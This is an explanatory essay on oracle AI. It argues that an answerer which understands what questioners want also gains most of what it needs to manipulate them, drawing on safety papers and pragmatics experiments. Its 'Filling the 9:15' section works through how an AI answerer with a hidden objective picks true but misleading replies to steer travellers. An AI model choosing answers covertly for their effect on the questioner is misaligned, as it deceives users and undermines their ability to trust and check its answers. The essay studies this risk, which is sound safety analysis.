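# Oracle AI and the conflict between understanding a question and limiting what the system knows of the questioner

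## What an oracle AI is, and the argument in brief

An oracle AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The idea developed in the 2000s among philosophers and programmers worried about superintelligence, meaning a machine much better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, which hosted much of the discussion, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He and two Oxford colleagues later wrote the main academic paper on the subject, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which concluded that an AI limited to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

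Narrow oracles are everywhere. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* (2014) is the pocket calculator, which worries no one. The debate concerns a system that could answer almost any question asked in ordinary language, and do so better than the best human expert. Bostrom contrasts such an oracle with two other kinds of AI, genies and sovereigns. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives.

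### Why an answerer looked safer

In *Re: Passive AI* (December 2005), a message to the SL4 mailing list, Bostrom made an early case for oracle AI. He compared two instructions for a machine. One was to remake the world in accordance with "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The other was to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print ten pages. Bostrom thought the second was easier to specify, though he added that he had no settled opinion about oracles. He also liked that people could ask an oracle for a cancer drug, or ask what would happen if they took some step, before anyone switched on a machine able to transform the world by itself.

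*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*, develops the same hunch. If libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists each tried to build a safe AI that acts on its own, each group would have to put most of its values into the machine, and those values would differ. If they each tried to build a safe oracle, they would all want a system that stayed in its box and answered questions accurately. Human values take a very long description, so the safe oracle comes out many orders of magnitude easier when difficulty is measured roughly by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description. The paper offers that figure only as a heuristic. The comparison also depends heavily on the word "accurately", and the groups may agree on it mainly because they have not yet had to define it.

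An oracle also leaves a person to decide whether to act on its advice. Bostrom argues in the book that anyone planning to confine a genie securely might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. This protection is limited, because a malicious or foolish questioner can still carry out a terrible blueprint. Even a perfectly behaved oracle would not prevent such misuse.

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, disputed the claim that a question-answerer would need no goals. He pointed out that telling the time from a watch doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but it depends on a well-made watch, a practised turn of the head and a brain shaped by a long period of evolution. A machine that gives superhuman answers has to search for them, choosing what to find out, which methods to try and which response to give. Yudkowsky held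 that a search this powerful is dangerous to be near, even when its only object is an answer, unless the system also cares about the consequences that people care about.

He allowed that somebody might build an oracle, but he complained that its supporters had hidden the difficulty inside the instructions. He thought it was a big technical problem to make a system do nothing except answer the programmers' questions "the way the programmers meant them", though this sounds like a small constraint. His reason was that a machine would not find a ready-made category in the world for what the programmers meant.

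### Influence through answers, and the case for ignorance

An oracle with no machinery or network connection can still influence people through its answers. The companion paper describes an oracle that could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would work on them, while exploiting rivalries and the weak points of institutions. Limiting its replies to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow such a campaign considerably, but the system could still push people in some direction through which answers it gave. The LessWrong entry lists the same danger for systems that only make predictions, since people act on predictions.

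This is manipulation, which means choosing an answer for its effect on the questioner, covertly and against what the questioner would want. Both conditions matter. A teacher also picks examples for their effect on the pupil, but this is not manipulation, because the pupil came to learn and would not object if they found out how the teacher chose them.

If influence over people depends on knowledge of people, an obvious precaution is to limit what the system knows about them. The designers would leave out human models, meaning any part of a system that represents or predicts what people believe, want, approve of or do. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes the general design as an AI that its builders have kept from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Preventing manipulation of the programmers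 is one of several aims. Another is to avoid simulating people in such detail that the simulations might themselves suffer. The article calls the restriction "very severe", though such a system could still understand materials and technology extremely well, perhaps well enough for achievements that would change the course of history.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered the same precaution for oracles, which would deny detailed knowledge of human beings to an oracle that dealt only with technical questions. They conceded that an oracle cannot answer social and economic questions without that knowledge. An oracle can work out which alloy will survive a given temperature from facts about metal, but it cannot predict what a new payroll tax will do to employment without knowing how employers and workers behave.

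Keeping even the technical oracle ignorant of its questioners would take deliberate effort. The companion paper points out that a superintelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question, and that the people asking could not tell how much they had revealed. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) adds that an AI is much more likely to pick up a model of humans if it learns from human writing and video than if it learns in a computer-generated environment. Chatbots trained on internet text therefore probably start out with such a model.

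### Literal and intended readings

An oracle may need to know about people to work out what a person is asking, even when the subject is steel. It may therefore not be possible to have one oracle for physics that knows nothing of people and some other arrangement for economics.

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom require an oracle's answers to have "informative accuracy", meaning that they must be true and must inform the person who asked. In their example, an oracle required only to give true answers is asked who will win an election. It could reply with a list of where the atoms will be once the votes are in. The list might be flawless, and in some sense it would contain the result, but nobody could get the winner's name from it.

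A question can be read literally, as asking only what its words say, or as intended, as asking what the questioner wanted to find out. Requiring answers to be informative, and not just true, pushes a system towards the intended reading, but informativeness, unlike truth, depends on the reader. A table of stress measurements informs a metallurgist but confuses a mayor who wants to know whether the bridge is safe. So the instruction in Bostrom's 2005 message, to find the most accurate answer, needs a further clause about the person who will read it. The rival groups in the companion paper would probably still agree on that clause, though it makes the instruction longer and harder to write than they had supposed.

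The dispute is over how much longer, and the election example doesn't settle it. Any system that has learned how English speakers use the phrase "who will win" will reply with a name. It needs to know only that convention, and nothing about the questioner's character, hopes or blind spots. Harder cases arise when the same words serve different purposes. A bookmaker who asks who will win wants odds. The trailing candidate's campaign manager, asking in the same words six weeks before the vote, may want to know what could still change the result.

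One way out of the conflict is for the oracle to ask the user clarifying questions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *search engines and oracles* suspected that this would be necessary because a typed query often lacks the context needed to interpret it. The commenter added that the oracle could learn to resolve some ambiguities by predicting the user's replies. This is sensible, but predicting how someone will explain what they meant already requires a model of that person, even if a limited one.

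### The argument in four premises

These considerations combine into one argument.

1. The words of a question often do not settle what the questioner wants, so an answer that goes by the words alone is often useless.
2. Recovering what the questioner wants takes a model of the questioner.
3. That model supplies most of what manipulation needs.
4. An answerer able to manipulate is riskier and harder to check, even if nobody meant it to manipulate.

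Conclusion: an oracle cannot be both broadly useful and ignorant of people.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premises 3 and 4 explain why it matters, since a harmless model of the questioner would be no cause for concern. Showing that premise 3 is false would therefore leave the conclusion intact but remove most of the reason to worry about it. The words "broadly" and "ignorant" also leave designers some room. They can give up breadth by restricting the system to technical subjects or by accepting only questions in a formal language. Or they can give up complete ignorance by letting one component interpret the question and keeping its model of the questioner away from the component that works out the answer.

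Yudkowsky used premise 1 to argue against the early oracle proposals, and people still make a similar claim. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) treats how an AI interprets a goal as at least as important as whether it achieves the goal. The premise is qualified by "often", and some questions fall outside it. For example, a sub-entry of Arbital's *Oracle* describes an imagined system that reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. That question means the same thing whoever asks it, but the entry acknowledges that nobody can see how to use such a system to save the world.

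Kumar and Garrabrant support premise 2 even though they would like to see more research on AI that does without human models. They find it hard to see how a machine could turn a vaguely defined task into a correct specification without modelling humans. Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering in 2005, had made a similar point, that asking an oracle for a plan of action brings back the problem of "understanding intent" only slightly diluted. By contrast, *From Superinelligence*, one reader's notes on Bostrom's book, lists a "reduced need to understand human intention" among the points in favour of oracles. The notes are thin evidence for what Bostrom held, but the comparison is plausible, because a genie that misreads a command may already have acted on it, while someone whose question is misread can usually ask again. An oracle still has to understand some of the questioner's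 intention, though, and its advantage shrinks if the questioner can't tell that it misread the question.

Premise 3 has been stated in the strongest terms but so far has the least proof. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change or a bug could turn a system with accurate models of people into one that uses those models against them. In *Privacy as a component of AI alignment*, Adele Lopez writes that a simple request seems fine to her, but that using a complete model of someone's mind to phrase things so that the person does exactly what the speaker wants crosses an important line. The Arbital article on behaviourist genies leaves open a way to deny the premise. It imagines an exception for the programmers, under which the AI has a more refined model of some of their intentions that is "not good enough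 to psychologically manipulate" them. This assumes that an AI can know enough about what people want to be useful without knowing how to manipulate them. The article lists such a model among the things that builders might need but gives no method for producing one.

The main advocates of premise 4 are again Kumar and Garrabrant. People have to judge whether an oracle's answers are good, and their approval is weaker evidence if the system has a model of human judgement. A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that ignorance adds much safety, because they find it hard to imagine builders who can more or less control an AI until it starts thinking about people. The commenter calls such a failure a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in another way. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes that ignorance will make a badly designed system safe.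 It is a weaker reply to the point about checking, which also applies to a well-designed system, because people still have to judge answers from a system that knows what they find convincing.

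## What an answerer must know about the person asking

The "model of the questioner" that premise 2 requires could be a detailed picture of one person or only a rough idea of why anyone would ask the question. Designers who hope to keep an oracle ignorant of people should worry much more about the detailed picture. Since the 1970s, psychologists and linguists have studied what answerers know and how they use it, but nearly all of their evidence comes from people answering other people.

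### Four kinds of knowledge

For *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979), an assistant telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area and asked each about one thing. She asked thirty small shops, such as florists and delicatessens, "Do you close before seven tonight?" Read literally, the question calls for yes or no, but only 13% of the shops gave just that answer, while 84% told her when they closed. None of them had spoken with her earlier in the study, and they had heard little more than one sentence from her. Answerers like these rely on four kinds of knowledge.

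Most basically, an answerer must know what words mean and how people conventionally use them. English speakers use "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" to ask for the closing time, and none of the thirty merchants who heard it confirmed that they could. Less idiomatic wording makes people more likely to answer the literal question. When the caller asked bank clerks "Are you able to tell me" the interest rate on a savings account, 35% of them answered the question about their ability, against 12% when she used "Can you". Conventions also help with exaggeration. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a speaker who claims to have paid a million dollars for a coffee. The listener works out that the remark is about how the speaker felt, not about the sum, and concludes that the speaker resented the price. An oracle can learn these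 conventions, like the meaning of "who will win", without learning anything about the person typing.

Conventions don't explain why the florists gave their closing times, because "Do you close before seven?" is not a set phrase for asking when a shop closes. The florists had to guess why somebody would phone with that question, and the obvious guess is that the caller hoped to come by that evening. Guessing this takes knowledge of what people in general want when they ask such a thing, which Clark's restaurateurs also had. When the caller asked "Do you accept Master Charge cards?", 94% of those who did just said yes. When she asked "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?", 89% of those who took any told her which. Clark's explanation is that someone with only one card will name it, while someone who asks about kinds of cards probably owns several but not all of them, and needs to know which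 ones the restaurant takes. Among the restaurateurs who had to answer no to a question about credit cards in general, 38% mentioned that they took personal cheques.

Knowledge of the individual covers this particular person's goals and beliefs. In Clark's study, the caller told liquor merchants "I've got $5 to spend" and asked whether a fifth of Jim Beam (a fifth of a gallon of whiskey) cost more than $5. Two-thirds of them gave an explicit yes or no, compared with half when she opened with "I want to buy some bourbon" instead. Later modellers rightly cite this as evidence that answerers adjust to the questioner's goal, but the difference only just passes a one-sided significance test. Mentioning a budget hardly changed what she learned, since merchants named the price in 66% of the calls that mentioned one and 68% of the others.

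Finally, an answerer may have a response model, which predicts what a person will believe or do after hearing a given answer. A restaurateur who takes only Visa can truthfully say yes to "Do you accept credit cards?", but the caller will then assume that he takes all the major ones. Of the restaurateurs who heard one of the two general questions, all those who accepted a single card went on to say what they accepted, compared with 60% of those who accepted all five. A bare yes would have been true for both groups but would have misled only the callers to one-card restaurants, and the restaurateurs behaved as if they had foreseen this. Clark acknowledges that naming one card is less work than naming five, but points out that restaurateurs who took all five usually said something like "all major credit cards", which is just as short.

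### What a literal answer costs

Premise 1's claim that literal answers are "often useless" is too strong for most of these calls. When a restaurateur said only yes, the caller asked which cards he took and had her list a few seconds later. In an earlier round of calls, made without any opening remark, 22% of the liquor merchants answered the Jim Beam question with only yes or no. The caller learned less than she wanted from those merchants, but she could have asked again.

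Later experiments allow a rough estimate of the loss. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which participants read a short scene and typed a reply to a yes-or-no question. In one scene the participant tends bar at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" Participants mostly offered an alternative, although "no" would have fully answered the literal question. The most common reply to scenes of this sort named only the closest substitute, here the iced coffee. In a second experiment with different scenes, a bare "no" made up 8% of replies, a lower share than among the merchants who were asked questions by telephone, perhaps because the researchers had asked participants to be helpful.

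Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) modelled replies like these in *Relevant answers to polar questions*. The model required knowing how much each drink was worth to the customer, which other participants rated on a slider from 0 to 100. Linglib, an online library that restates linguistic models in code, lists the values for a customer who wants iced tea: 96 for iced tea, 57 for iced coffee, 36 for soda and 24 for Chardonnay. Leaving with nothing is worth 34, a value estimated by fitting the model to people's replies rather than measured directly. A bare "no" therefore loses 23 of the 57 points available, or about 40%.

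A customer disappointed by an answer can ask what else there is. The worst losses come when the questioner doesn't know there is anything more to ask. For example, a traveller who is told that the 9:15 goes to Leeds has no reason to ask about the 9:30, even if it would suit them better.

### Inferring the goal and choosing the answer

The real subject of a conversation is often implicit, as *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* points out, and the participants may have to infer it. Many linguists who model such inferences use the Rational Speech Act framework, which grew out of a 2012 paper by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. It treats listeners as reasoning about a speaker who chose words to inform somebody. In *Why do you ask?*, Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues extended the framework from single remarks to a question and its answer.

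The first step is goal inference. Write q for the question and g for a goal that the questioner might have:

P(g|q) ∝ P(q|g) × P(g)

P(g), the prior, is how common the goal is among people who might be asking. P(q|g), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would choose this question. The answerer multiplies the two for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1 (∝ means "is proportional to"). This gives the posterior P(g|q), the probability of each goal given the question.

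The answerer then picks the answer a that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ P(g|q) × V(g, what a person with goal g does on hearing a)

The sum runs over all the goals, and V measures how well the person's action serves the goal. The 2025 model works broadly like this, with further terms for how informative and how long an answer is. In the earlier model of Hawkins and colleagues, a good answer leaves the hearer believing the truth about whatever the hearer wanted to know.

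Both models therefore contain a response model, so a designer cannot allow goal inference and exclude response models altogether. To compute V, the answerer has to predict what the person will do on hearing the answer. In the earlier model, a component called the interpreter predicts what the person will believe. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a "literal answerer" that does not guess goals, but it still uses the interpreter because it favours answers that convey the facts. The "informative accuracy" that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted from an oracle thus requires some prediction of what the reader will believe.

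These response models include very little about the reader, however. The interpreter represents a reader who believes the answer, rules out every possibility that conflicts with it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In the 2025 model, this reader then chooses the best option available. The models leave out vanity, tiredness and favourite authorities, so any two readers with the same goal and prior beliefs respond identically. Real answerers need to know more when addressing someone who may not follow the answer, such as a mayor looking at a table of stress measurements, but the extra knowledge is mostly of what that person can understand.

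### The 9:15 to Leeds

An invented example shows how far general knowledge can go. Someone on a station platform asks, "Does the 9:15 go to Leeds?" It does, but the 9:30 arrives an hour earlier. Suppose the questioner wants either to reach Leeds early or to be on that particular train, perhaps because a friend is already aboard.

Nine in ten people on the platform have goal A, so its prior is 0.9 and goal B's is 0.1. Many people with goal A would have asked which train is quickest, so the likelihood of this wording under goal A is only 0.4. Nearly everyone with goal B would ask about the 9:15 by name, so the likelihood under goal B is 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.36 for goal A and 0.09 for goal B, and dividing these by their sum, 0.45, gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. The wording doubles the probability of goal B, but goal A is still the better guess.

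| Reply | Worth under goal A (0.8) | Worth under goal B (0.2) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "Yes, but the 9:30 arrives earlier" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Whichever reply suits the known goal | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The longer reply scores slightly below 1 under goal B because the traveller has to listen to a remark about a train they don't want. An answerer who knew this traveller's goal could leave the remark out when it wasn't needed. Knowing about travellers in general raises the expected worth from 0.2 to 0.98, and knowing this traveller's goal adds the last 0.02.

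The answerer can also be badly wrong about travellers without doing harm. The longer reply is better than the bare "Yes" whenever the posterior probability of goal A exceeds one in eleven, which with these likelihoods takes a prior of only about 18%. A clerk who believed that only one traveller in five wanted to arrive early would still give the right answer. General knowledge works so well here because one short clause serves both goals.

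The zero in the table depends on the response model. "Yes" is worthless under goal A only if the traveller boards the 9:15 without asking more, and an answerer who did not foresee this would see nothing wrong with a bare yes. An answerer with the same forecast could also choose a false "No" for a traveller with goal A, who would then look for another train. The published models avoid this kind of manipulation only by excluding untrue answers.

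### Whether people reason this way

People may volunteer extra information out of habit, without inferring the questioner's goal. A florist might mention the closing time because doing so has saved a second question before. Hawkins and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a game that nobody had played. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale sit behind four gates. The questioner wants to find one of them, but can ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?". The answerer knows where all four are and opens one gate. Read literally, "dog?" fits the dalmatian as well as the poodle. But a questioner who wanted the dalmatian would have asked for it by name, so "dog?" probably means the poodle. Clark's restaurateurs could reason the same way about a caller who didn't name Master Charge, since someone with that card would have named it.

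The 114 participants included in the analysis mostly behaved as goal inference predicts, opening the poodle's gate for "dog?", the cat's for "pet?" and the whale's for "animal?". The model with goal inference correlated with their choices at 0.95. A model designed to give informative answers to the question exactly as worded reached 0.80, and the literal answerer predicted that people would open gates at random. The comparison is fair, though the researchers tuned a parameter to maximize the correlation.

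Other results from the same work were weaker. In a pilot whose instructions put less stress on the questioner's constraints, some participants seemed to infer goals and others to answer the question as worded. Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether questioners rely on answerers to infer their goals. Forty people had to find a dalmatian or a poodle by asking either "dalmatian?" or "cat?". When they wanted the poodle they favoured "cat?", as the model predicts, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.058) and the preference disappeared when the researchers looked only at each person's first attempt. So answerers often infer goals, at least when something prompts them to think about the questioner, but the evidence that questioners rely on this is poor.

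The second experiment in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, by Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, tested how answerers use facts about a particular person's situation. Each question came with one of two backgrounds, while the available alternatives stayed the same. In one example, someone asks to borrow a blanket, and the participant has none but does have a sleeping bag, some bubble wrap, a pillow and a carpet. The person asking is either a friend hosting a sleepover or a roommate who has to pack a large mirror for transport. Across the twelve pairs of scenes, people suggested different things depending on the background. A third of replies mentioned only the item that the researchers had judged best for that background, another third mentioned some mixture of plausible substitutes, and 3% listed everything.

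Knowing what blankets are generally for doesn't settle this case, because people ordinarily use them for both bedding and padding. The answerer also needs to know that the person asking is packing a mirror, but nothing about her temperament or weaknesses. "Knowledge of the individual" can therefore be much less intimate than the phrase suggests.

General knowledge of what people want also seems easy to acquire without studying any particular person. The 2025 model relied on strangers' ratings of how well one item would replace another. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, for the same ratings. Its averages accounted for 92% of the variation in the human averages in one set of scenes and 87% in the other. gpt-4o-mini had no information about the customers in the scenes, and had presumably learned from text which substitutes people accept.

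The 2025 model needed different settings to match the two sets of scenes. One setting controls how much an answerer cares about the questioner's decision rather than about conveying information. According to Linglib, its best value is 0.96 for the drinks and 0.29 for scenes like the blanket. If its value has to change that much between two such similar tasks, the model is not yet a reliable guide to how much people rely on predicting what the questioner will do.

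### Where general knowledge runs out

Suppose that a question fits ten goals equally well and the answer has room to address only one. The answer scores 1 if it addresses the right goal and 0 otherwise. An answerer with only general knowledge has an expected score of at most 0.1, while one that knows the questioner's goal scores 1. If the answer has room for several goals, the answerer should cover the most probable ones, and its expected score is their combined posterior probability. Knowing the individual's goal adds the remaining probability. This gain is small when a few goals account for most of the probability, as on the station platform, or when the answer can be long.

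An answerer that doesn't know the person usually makes up for it with a longer answer. Bostrom's 2005 message allowed the machine ten pages, which might be enough for all ten goals, but longer answers take more reading. In Linglib's simplified version of the iced tea scene, a reply that lists all three drinks is worth 7.1 points out of 10 to a customer whose wishes are slightly uncertain, against 5.6 for a reply that mentions only the iced coffee. The model also subtracts about one point for each drink mentioned, which puts the iced coffee reply ahead by roughly 4.3 to 4.0. People will probably accept much more reading when the question is more important than a choice of drink.

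The companion paper to *Thinking inside the box* considered restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as a way to slow manipulation. That restriction removes this substitute altogether. The Leeds traveller would get only a yes, worth 0.2, and even an oracle that knew the traveller's goal could not use that knowledge.

Many real questions resemble the one about the train. People who ask about opening hours, or whether two medicines are safe together, mostly want the same few things, and an extra sentence can cover the exceptions. Many technical questions are similar. An engineer who asks which alloy will survive 900 degrees almost certainly also wants to know if it cracks when welded, and an oracle could know this without knowing anything about the engineer. The request for a cancer drug that Bostrom imagined is partly like this, since everyone wants the drug to work without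 killing the patient, but patients differ over which side effects they would accept.

A request for personal advice often doesn't show which of many possible goals matters most to the person asking. Someone who asks "Should I take the job in Aberdeen?" may care most about the salary, a sick parent, a partner's career or getting away from a bad manager. A ten-page answer that covered all of these would mostly tell the person things they already knew. A request for a letter to an estranged sister is harder still to answer, because the person will send only one letter and it has to suit them both. Policy questions require less knowledge of the individual. A minister, an employer and a union official who ask what a new payroll tax will do are interested in different consequences, but an answerer can mostly infer which ones from their jobs.

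Even in the ten-goal case, the oracle may be missing only a little information. Picking one goal out of ten takes a single decimal digit, which the questioner can often supply in a sentence, as Clark's caller did with her $5, or in reply to a clarifying question. Premise 2 is therefore true of nearly every question if "a model of the questioner" means some idea of what such people want and how they will take an answer. If the phrase means detailed knowledge of one person, the premise is true of far fewer questions, mainly those where the questioner can't or won't state the goal. Someone who asks about Aberdeen, for example, may not have admitted, even privately, that they want the job in order to leave a marriage. An oracle could address that goal only if it had learned things about the person that were not in the question.

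## How the same knowledge serves manipulation

A clerk who can guess why a traveller is asking about the 9:15 can also guess which reply will get that traveller to take it. Premise 3 is the general claim that a model of a person good enough to help them provides most of what is needed to manipulate them. A small worked example can test much of this claim, but only after manipulation has been defined.

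### What counts as manipulation

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the existing definitions and found that they draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise the score it receives in training. To find incentives, the researchers draw a diagram with arrows running from the system's actions, through the things they affect, to its score. If a path to the score runs through something about a person, such as their mood or choice of train, the system has an incentive to control it. The system may never act on that incentive, perhaps because it lacks the ability.

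A system has intent in their sense if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has an inner life. This excludes a system that does something manipulative while trying out moves at random. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They also report a proposal that an action harms people if, on balance, they would have been better off without it.

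The definition of manipulation used so far is choosing an answer for its effect on the questioner, covertly and against what the questioner would want. "Choosing an answer for its effect" covers both incentive and intent. The definition refers to what the questioner would want rather than to harm, because judging harm means deciding what is good for somebody else. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms. Making people donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, since many never change the default, and it is hard to say whether this harms them. It is a little easier to ask whether they would object if they learned why the form has that default. For recommender systems, which pick what people see online, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand what influence they want, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The later answer is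 less reliable, because the influence may have changed what the person approves of. The definition therefore uses the wishes the questioner had when asking.

This definition separates manipulation from informing, persuasion and coercion. A clerk informs a traveller by choosing a reply that tells them what they were trying to find out. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, as when a clerk says "Take the 9:15, we're trying to fill it and it has a buffet car." They call it coercion when the person knows about it but does not assent, as when the clerk refuses to sell tickets for any other train. Deceiving someone means intending them to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, and true statements can do this. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about real recent crashes. Carroll and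 colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and other manipulation need not create any false belief.

Readers know that an oracle's answers affect them, but they usually can't see what the oracle was trying to achieve. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of how to warn users about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites an experiment in which agents with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs while giving everyday advice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but cautions that it can be a poor guide in particular cases. For example, a notice saying that the railway sponsors the assistant would make its influence less covert, but the assistant still wouldn't tell the traveller about the 9:30.

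### Filling the 9:15

In the earlier example, the answerer gave a probability of 0.8 to goal A, reaching Leeds early, and 0.2 to goal B, taking the 9:15 in particular. A helpful answerer therefore mentioned the faster 9:30.

Now suppose the railway company has empty seats on the 9:15 and changes only the objective. The system scores each reply a by the probability that the traveller boards the 9:15 after hearing it:

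Σ P(g|q) × B(g, a)

B is 1 if a person with goal g boards the 9:15 on hearing a, and 0 otherwise. After a bare "Yes", travellers with either goal board it, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. After the longer reply, only those with goal B board it, which gives 0.2. The table also includes a false "No", on the assumption that anyone in a hurry who hears it finds the 9:30.

| Reply | Expected worth to the traveller | Probability of boarding the 9:15 |
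|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Yes, but the 9:30 arrives earlier" | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| "No" (false) | 0.8 | 0 |

The system now answers "Yes". Its probabilities for the traveller's goals and its forecasts of what the traveller will do are the same as before, and only the quantity it maximises has changed. In a real program this change might be a one-line edit.

The manipulative reply is also true, and it answers exactly the question the traveller asked. Literal reading, which seemed the cautious policy for an oracle that knows little about people, here produces the reply a manipulator would choose. A rule against lying would not protect the traveller, because no lie could fill the train better than "Yes". The false "No" would even serve the average traveller better than the truth, at 0.8 against 0.2, though the traveller whose friend is on the 9:15 would miss the train.

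The helpful answerer already meets two of the four criteria. It has an incentive to influence the traveller because its score depends on what the traveller does, and it has intent because it picks replies by forecasting that influence. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on it. The railway's edit adds an aim that the traveller doesn't know about and would object to.

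A slight change in the objective may not change the answer. Suppose the system's score gives a weight of w to filling the train and 1 − w to the traveller's interests. The bare "Yes" scores higher than the longer reply only when w exceeds about 0.49, because the traveller has so much to lose. If the 9:30 were only a few minutes faster, taking the 9:15 might be worth 0.9 to someone in a hurry. The bare "Yes" would then be worth 0.92 on average and the longer reply still 0.98, so a weight of 0.07 would be enough to change the answer. A slightly biased oracle would therefore answer well when the questioner has much at stake and badly when each person loses only a little, and people seldom investigate small losses.

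The manipulator can also manage with less knowledge than the helper. The helper needs at least a rough idea of how likely each goal is, whereas a bare "Yes" fills the train at least as well as the longer reply whatever the probabilities are. But the manipulator depends on the traveller not asking anything else. If the traveller asks whether there is a faster train, a system that isn't allowed to lie has to reveal the 9:30 or dodge the question, and dodging convincingly takes a better model of the person. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for a single answer to a trusting questioner. Longer interactions may bring more risk of discovery but also more opportunities. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't make anyone addicted in one step but might do it over many.

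### Steering someone who knows

A traveller who knew the railway's objective would be suspicious of a bare "Yes". In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far one person can steer another who is fully rational and knows what the first is trying to do. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and whom to subpoena, but must by law report the outcome honestly.

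Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate is 60%.

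The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, so this isn't manipulation as defined here. But she gains nothing from the investigation. Her verdict is right for all of the 40% of defendants she acquits and half of the 60% she convicts, or 70% in total, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing. The prosecutor got these convictions using only two facts about her, what she believed at the start and how sure she must be to convict.

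The judge's rationality does limit the prosecutor, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). No design could therefore make her convict everyone. The model also assumes that the prosecutor can't hide the result, but the station example has no such rule. The traveller doesn't know there was anything to report about the 9:30, and so can't allow for the omission.

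### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a sensibly designed AI would have no reason to steer anybody. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum post, reproduces his argument, which was part of a critique of the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to reject it or change the settings. He called this kind of program a tool. It works out which action would maximise some quantity and summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent does the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deliberately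 mislead users in how it displayed its results.

He distinguished tools from oracles, which he had mostly seen described as hostile machines in a box or as machines with a carefully designed goal of being helpful. A tool in his sense still affects the world through its answers, so the question of manipulation also applies to it.

Karnofsky had written out the design a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who was more worried about AI. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), one function works out what the user wants. The program then predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it by how well it meets those wants and passes the best action to a reporting function, which breaks it into parts and shows what to expect at different times. Karnofsky thought that only the predicting function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers,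 and Tallinn replied that this was the function that worried him. He suspected that the system was either safe only because it fell well short of people at something crucial, such as programming or predicting human behaviour, or a full oracle that looked safe because they were considering only narrow uses. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and thought it might be impossible to predict people very precisely even with far greater intelligence, just as people can't predict exactly what an insect will do.

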